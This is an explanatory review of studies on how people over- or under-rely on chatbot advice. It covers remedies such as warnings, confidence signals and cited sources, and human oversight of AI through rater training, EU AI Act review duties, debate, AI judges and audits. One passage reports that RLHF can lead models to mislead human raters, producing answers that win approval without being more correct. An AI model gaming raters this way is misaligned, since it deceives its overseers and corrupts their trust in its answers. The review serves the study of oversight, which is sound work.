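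Experts who have already reached their own answer mostly err by rejecting good advice, while lay people who ask a chatbot mostly err by accepting bad advice. The dermatologists, the 227 radiologists and the kidney trial all show this error in experts, as do the professional forecasters who gave little weight to advice from any source. Lay people in Shaw and Nave's experiments adopted 73% of the wrong answers they read, and most people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues started out trusting an LLM they knew nothing about.

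Neither tendency is universal. Lay people give too little weight to numerical advice, and the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study got about half of their diagnoses wrong when they saw wrong advice before forming a view. The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference between the groups. In many experiments, experts give an answer before they see the advice, while people usually turn to a chatbot before they have an answer.

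How much harm comes from following wrong AI advice or ignoring correct advice depends on how often the AI is right. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so accepting its answers led to many errors. The dermatologists' AI was right four times out of five, and they lost 15 times as many right answers by ignoring it as by following it. As AI becomes more accurate, experts who ignore it will lose more right answers, and lay people who trust it will accept fewer wrong ones.

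## What brings trust closer to accuracy?

Experts who ignore good advice and lay people who accept bad advice both need help telling which answers are right. Raising the experts' reliance on every answer, or lowering the lay people's, doesn't provide that help. A remedy does so only if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

In the invented example below, a chatbot disagrees with its users on 200 questions and is right on 100 of them.

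| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| General warning | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Informative signal | 80 | 45 | 35 |

The warning prevents 15 cases of overreliance and causes 15 of underreliance. The signal prevents the same 15 cases of overreliance without causing any underreliance. The warning also becomes less useful as the chatbot becomes more accurate. If the chatbot were right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements, the same warning would stop people from following 15 wrong answers and 135 right ones. It would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as missing a right one.

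How often people follow an AI's advice doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They could be right on every question if they override only its errors, or on just a third of the questions if they override only its correct answers.

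The combination of pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment did widen the gap.

### Warnings

Many chatbots show a notice that they can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a similar reminder with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third got the reasoning without the final answer.

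These are the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The reminder was the only remedy that clearly improved the balance between the two rates (p = 0.04), and it took people hardly any extra time. But it had no clear benefit in the jar task, and with three remedies, two tasks and several measures, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. A reminder that is the same on every answer also doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can help only by prompting people to check. Bo and colleagues mention a classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' reliance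 on wrong answers, but expect people to start ignoring a warning they see all the time.

### Stating the system's accuracy

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that it was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and told only some participants how accurate it was.

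People who didn't know that their adviser was right only 20% of the time ended up less accurate than they had been alone, but telling them the figure prevented this. An adviser that was right 60% of the time improved people's accuracy by similar amounts whether or not they knew the figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the difference to people's expectations, which were too high for the poor advisers and about right for the good one.

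Disclosing advisers' accuracy can help people decide which advisers to ignore, but not which of an adviser's answers to trust, because the same accuracy figure applies to all of them. Disclosure may also have little effect on people who overrate themselves, like the dermatologists who rejected most of their AI's corrections despite knowing its accuracy.

A single accuracy figure for a chatbot could mislead people, since they tend to carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to another. Separate figures for subjects such as drug doses and tax law would be more useful, but someone would have to measure them.

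### Expressing uncertainty

Expressions of doubt can vary from one answer to the next, unlike an overall accuracy figure, and people respond strongly to their wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's".

People respond to signs of confidence even when those signs are uninformative. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The researchers put signs of high or low confidence on right and wrong answers alike. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also got 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence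 signs affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. One of the wrong answers gave a maximum daily dose about three times the one in the right answer. Participants were rating a stranger's conversation, though, and people might read more carefully before taking a drug.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a similar effect on decisions. In their experiment, 184 people solved logic puzzles and then saw suggestions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but by only 2 points when its confidence was misleading. These figures compare confidence labels that are always accurate with labels that are always misleading. A real system would produce some of each, so its benefit would probably fall somewhere in between.

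### When does a model's confidence help?

Expressed doubt is useful only if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, h the share of right answers on which it sounds sure, and f the share of wrong answers on which it sounds sure. Then

chance that a sure answer is right = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and confidently words 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. Its confident answers are then right 89% of the time and its unsure answers 57% of the time. If it also confidently words 80% of its wrong answers, confident and unsure answers are each right 80% of the time, and someone who rejects the unsure ones rejects four right answers for every wrong one.

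Unsure answers can still be worth using, even when the signal is informative. In the first case, most unsure answers are right, so a user who would be right only half the time working alone should accept them or have them checked.

LLMs' internal confidence partly indicates whether their answers are correct, and in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, wording that matched this confidence helped readers judge the answers. But the confidence systems display is often too high, and people rarely notice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 126 people an AI that identified cities in photographs with 70% accuracy. Its suggestions raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its stated confidence averaged 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it averaged 80% and 6.5 when it averaged 60%. Only 26% of those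 given the overconfident AI recognised the problem.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the mismatch and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% recognised the overconfidence. They followed fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones, and their results were no better overall.

More detailed displays of an AI's uncertainty haven't brought trust closer to accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an LLM's answers, half of them wrong. Shading the words the model was less sure of raised agreement by about six points for right and wrong answers alike. A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%, so people apparently used it instead of checking. Neither display made people more accurate, nor did a single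 score for the whole answer.

Other studies found mixed results from showing people the AI's confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), it reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The results could differ because the confidence shown was more informative in one study than in the other.

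### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives people something to check, but it also makes an answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from an LLM that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

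| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who had no other help agreed more with wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Kim and colleagues cite several earlier experiments, one of them with LLMs, in which explanations also increased reliance on wrong answers.

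Providing sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on any of the links. When the LLM was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. People who clicked also took longer, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1 for those who didn't.

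These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant. Real sources can also mislead. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up correct answers because a source seemed to support a wrong one.

Contradictions in an explanation can also reveal an error. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the LLM said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. Only three explanations had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

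### Answering first, or working for the answer

Some designs force people to think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait or give their own answer first. Bo and colleagues made everyone answer first, so they couldn't measure the effect of that step, although they suspect it reduces overreliance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first. Extra time alone may not help much, since Shaw and Nave's participants did poorly even without a time limit.

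Answering before seeing the AI's advice does at least give people an independent view to compare with it, provided the AI hasn't seen their answer.

Leaving out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning, had results close to those of the invented warning in the first table. On the jar task, people followed helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and unhelpful advice 57% instead of 85%, counting any move towards the advice as following it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their first answer. Reflective questions did no better in *Engaging with AI*, where people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

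### A second opinion

Asking a second AI is quick, but it helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each right on 80 of 100 two-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32 questions, and checking those catches 16 of the first adviser's 20 errors. If they are both wrong on 12 questions, perhaps because they learned from the same material, they disagree on only 16. Checking those catches 8 of the first adviser's errors, and the other 12 look confirmed because both advisers gave the same answer.

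There is little evidence on how people react when a second adviser disagrees with the first. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had the full text, some had a search tool that retrieved relevant passages, and some had an LLM's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full text, with similar quality. People with the LLM's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. A second opinion seems most useful when it directs people to the relevant evidence.

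### Teaching people how AI fails

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of LLMs. Some of their 500 participants saw cards specifically about health, and some also learned how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in LLMs for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. Overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. Compared with the disclaimer, they raised confidence among people who already understood AI better and lowered it among those who like effortful thinking less.

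Nobody in that experiment had to accept or reject a right or wrong answer, so the lower trust could mean better judgement or just less use. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But the researchers measured that knowledge instead of teaching it, so other differences between people could explain the result. A 20-hour course didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from an LLM's errors.

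Experience using AI doesn't seem to replace training. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who used AI at least weekly overrelied on it in 29.9% of cases and underrelied on it in 43.5%. For people who used it about once a month, the figures were 28.9% and 41.4%.

### Outside the laboratory

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how people replied to chatbots in 489,283 real exchanges. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of those answers, though perhaps a third of these appeals were wrongly identified. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. The records may have lost some links, but chatbots rarely provided them, even though links were the remedy that worked best in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

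Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty, users were only about 10% more likely to check the answer, and about 4% more likely to dispute it, relative to accepting it. The uncertain wording may not explain even these small differences, because people may also hedge their own questions, or ask harder ones, in conversations where the chatbot sounds unsure. The transcripts don't show which answers were right or what users looked up elsewhere, so they can't show whether users did the extra checking on answers that were wrong.

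## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

In most of these studies, people judged AI answers for their own use, but overseers judge AI output on behalf of everyone it affects. Raters compare chatbots' answers, and companies use the raters' choices to train the next model. Professionals such as radiologists and benefits officers review an AI's recommendations before anyone acts on them. Voters, legislators and officials decide which decisions to hand to an AI. All three kinds of oversight depend on how well people can tell good output from bad.

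### Raters who train and rank models

Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company then fits a scoring model, usually called a reward model, to many such choices. In the standard version,

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. The company then adjusts the LLM so that its answers get higher scores. Public leaderboards can rank finished models from people's votes in much the same way.

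Correctness doesn't appear in the formula, so training rewards whatever raters believe is correct. If they choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 60% of the time, the wrong answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the LLM towards answers like it. Approval can therefore rise without answers becoming more correct, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found.

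Hiring more raters cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. If each of 101 raters independently picks the right answer 60% of the time, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. If an appealing wrong answer lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority picks the right answer only about 2% of the time. An answer's length, confident tone or flattery can cause shared mistakes because these sway many people in the same direction.

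There is little direct evidence on how often raters prefer the more correct answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (margin of error 59% to 82%). If the ties were split evenly, the figure would be 63%. An AI judge assigned the correctness scores, so the result shows only that people and the AI often agreed. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians graded the answers, and lay people called most of the inaccurate ones valid.

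### What EU law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes enabling the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
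- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. As with a second AI's opinion, the second check helps less if both people make the same mistakes.

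Article 14 mentions relying too much on AI but not relying too little. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study lost far more right answers by ignoring the AI than by following it, and a reviewer who guards only against automation bias could lose even more. Awareness may also do little by itself, since even training didn't fully protect physicians from an LLM's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias. Suppliers must make awareness possible, but the organisation using the system sets reviewers' workloads and deadlines.

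These duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

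### Can a duty to review make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so having an official who approves everything is enough to comply. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of these policies defines the term.

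Green bases his argument on evidence that people review algorithms' output badly. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found that their overrides were harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that human review gives policymakers a false sense of security, so they adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected or improved.

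Green also argues that human review shifts blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to put such a system into use.

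In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, it has to be good enough to do so.

Green's most general objection is that governments usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Reviewers can do this only if they have something the algorithm lacks.

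### When review works

Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have something the algorithm lacked. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong information, so some of its scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have given.

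Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. They couldn't see the correct score, so they must have noticed the risk in the call or the county's records. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers had chosen well.

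Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation. They investigated 66% of these cases overall and 57% of those the tool marked by mistake. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

The workers had time to look at the original records, authority to disagree and experience of deciding without the tool. The study couldn't separate the effects of these advantages, but access to the records was probably crucial, because the tool was using wrong information and the workers could see the correct version. They might not have noticed if the tool had reasoned badly from correct information. The result therefore counts against Green's claim that people can't provide reliable oversight, but only for errors that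 independent evidence can expose. Green mentions the study and says it is an open question how much oversight could improve.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a stricter list of what a reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Intentions can fail for ordinary reasons, for example when a manager counts cases per hour and the reviewer has little motive to reopen one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the system not hurt a reviewer's career, and that reviewers have to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system.

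An organisation can also measure whether review is working. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes these tests for people who review AI-written software, and most of them would suit other work:

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Competence | Plant known faults and count how many the reviewer catches unaided |
| Time | Compare typical review time with the time allowed |
| Information | Check decision records for missing evidence |
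| Vigilance | Compare how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong |
| Authority to stop the system | Time how long a stop takes in a drill |

Someone who never overrides an AI that is sometimes wrong isn't reviewing it. But overriding the AI as often as it is wrong is only weak evidence of good review, because the reviewer may be rejecting correct answers and accepting mistakes.

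Even excellent reviewers can't catch errors they never see, a point that *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes about public services. If a system sends only uncertain cases to a person,

share of errors caught = share of errors sent for review × share of those the reviewer catches

If a system sends 40% of its errors to human reviewers and they catch 70% of those, 72% of all its errors still get through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding people who monitor results over days or weeks, because a decline in accuracy or unfair treatment of a group may not show in any single case. It judges oversight by how much harm it prevents, which is a better standard than whether a person signed off.

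### Deciding how much to delegate

Officials and voters who decide whether an AI should handle benefit claims or medical referrals rarely examine its answers. They rely on test results, news reports and assurances from the people who want to use it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, belief in adequate safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. If the promise of human review reassures the public but the review doesn't catch errors, people may agree to delegate more to a system that is no more accurate than before.

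Green proposes that a government agency should first publish a written case for using an algorithm, with evidence that the algorithm works and that any planned human review works too. The agency could use the algorithm only after a public process had approved it. He suggests this starting point for dividing the work:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
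| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Green calls an algorithm "trustworthy" if rigorous tests support it, whether or not people trust it. That standard protects the decision from some of the errors in public opinion. But Germans in Rebitschek and colleagues' survey underestimated how often algorithms make mistakes, and a public vote could repeat that error if voters don't read the evidence. Accuracy also can't settle every case. Green would ban police facial recognition however accurate it became, because he thinks it violates civil liberties.

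### Experts instead of lay raters

Replacing lay raters with experts works only if the experts have the relevant skill, and asking them isn't a reliable way to find out. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people recruited online decided whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. Those who had described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the rest 69.0%. Local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%. The paper suggests the recruitment site hadn't made clear what kind of expertise it meant, which is a good reason to test raters before relying on them.

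Experts and lay people can also apply different standards. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how the two groups rated the empathy of messages on 21 measures. Typical agreement between them was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Lay people gave higher average ratings on 18 of the measures. Empathy ratings can't be checked against correct answers, so this doesn't show that experts are better at judging facts.

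Knowing that an AI wrote an answer can also bias experts, as it seems to have done with some physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study. Hiding the source removes that bias, but it doesn't help when the AI is better at the task than the expert, because the expert will usually be wrong when the two disagree.

### Debate before a human judge

Two models can argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable person judges which answer is right. Ideally, each model will expose the other's errors, so the person doesn't have to trust either.

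Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read in full, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used LLMs as debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

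Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that giving people short written arguments for and against an answer hardly changed their accuracy. But Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that when a model criticised a summary without defending an alternative, it helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

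The successful debates concerned stories, where a quotation can settle a dispute. A debate about a drug's side effects may depend on studies the judge can't assess, and then the more persuasive side could win. An accuracy of 88% is also too low for some purposes. If a model is right 95% of the time, giving the final say to a judge with 88% accuracy would make its answers worse.

### AI judges

Companies can also afford to have one model grade every answer another model gives. AI judges may be more consistent than lay raters. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, compared OpenAI's o3 with 468 online workers who assessed 900 responses. The model's agreement with the workers' average score was 0.58, while a typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. But individual ratings are noisy, so a consistent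 judge can match the average better than most people do, even when the average is wrong.

AI judges can have biases about who produced an answer. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave LLMs versions of the experiments by Castelo and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues. In mid-2024, all eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet on either the expert or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This time the models tended to favour the algorithm, often even when the expert had the better record.

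Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models in January 2026. The table shows how often a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the paper's statistical models.

| Models | When the expert was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

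The remaining preference for algorithms in the newer models' bets could be due to chance (p = 0.06). On average, these models rated experts and algorithms about equally, although they gave the algorithm the higher rating more often. A bias in one generation of AI judges may therefore disappear or reverse in the next, so anyone who relies on such a judge needs to retest it after each update. These models were choosing between forecasters, though, and a model that does this well could still be a poor judge of medical or legal answers.

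An AI judge may also share the errors of the model it is judging. For this reason, *Beyond accuracy* does not treat agreement between versions of one model family as independent evidence. Two advisers who learned from the same material can likewise confirm each other's mistakes.

### Testing against known answers

An audit gives the AI, or its human reviewer, cases whose answers the auditor already knows. Nobody has to judge whether an answer looks right. The size of the test limits what it can show. If a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the highest rate at which they could plausibly be missing errors (with 95% confidence) is roughly

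3 / n

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors in a test could still be missing one error in ten. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 planted errors, all caught. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer may catch every impossible drug dose and still miss a plausible wrong diagnosis.

The answers used to judge an AI's accuracy can also be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* compared an AI's document classifications with labels assigned by people, and acknowledges that some of those labels may be mistaken. A biopsy result is a more reliable check on a diagnosis than a second doctor's opinion. In lending and hiring, outcomes are known only for the people who got the loan or the job.

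### Checks that need no trust in the adviser

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how accurate the AI has been in the past.

Computers can now check much harder answers in the same way. In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges in a pyramid. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof for HOL Light and Isabelle, two programs that check every logical step. The project finished in 2014, and Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

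People still have to confirm that the statement the programs checked is the Kepler conjecture and not something easier, and they have to trust the programs. Both are far smaller tasks than judging the proof. Programs can also check software, but only against a precise description of what it should do. A proof that software meets its description doesn't protect against a security risk the description leaves out.

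The tasks that allow each check differ, as do the things people still have to take on trust:

| Check | Tasks that allow it | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Tasks on which tested experts do better than the AI | The experts' judgement |
| Debate | Questions that quotable evidence can settle, such as what a contract says | That the side with the right answer finds the evidence |
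| AI judges | Large volumes of similar answers, with people checking a sample | That the judge doesn't share the AI's errors |
| Audits | Repeated tasks with confirmed answers, such as scans followed by biopsies | That future cases resemble the test cases |
| Computer-checked proof | Mathematics, and software with a precise description | The description and the checking program |

Questions such as whether a city should ban single-use plastics, or whether someone should leave a marriage, don't fit well in any of these rows. A debate can bring out the arguments, and an audit can test the factual claims behind them. But the debate experiments could count judges' mistakes only because each question had a right answer.
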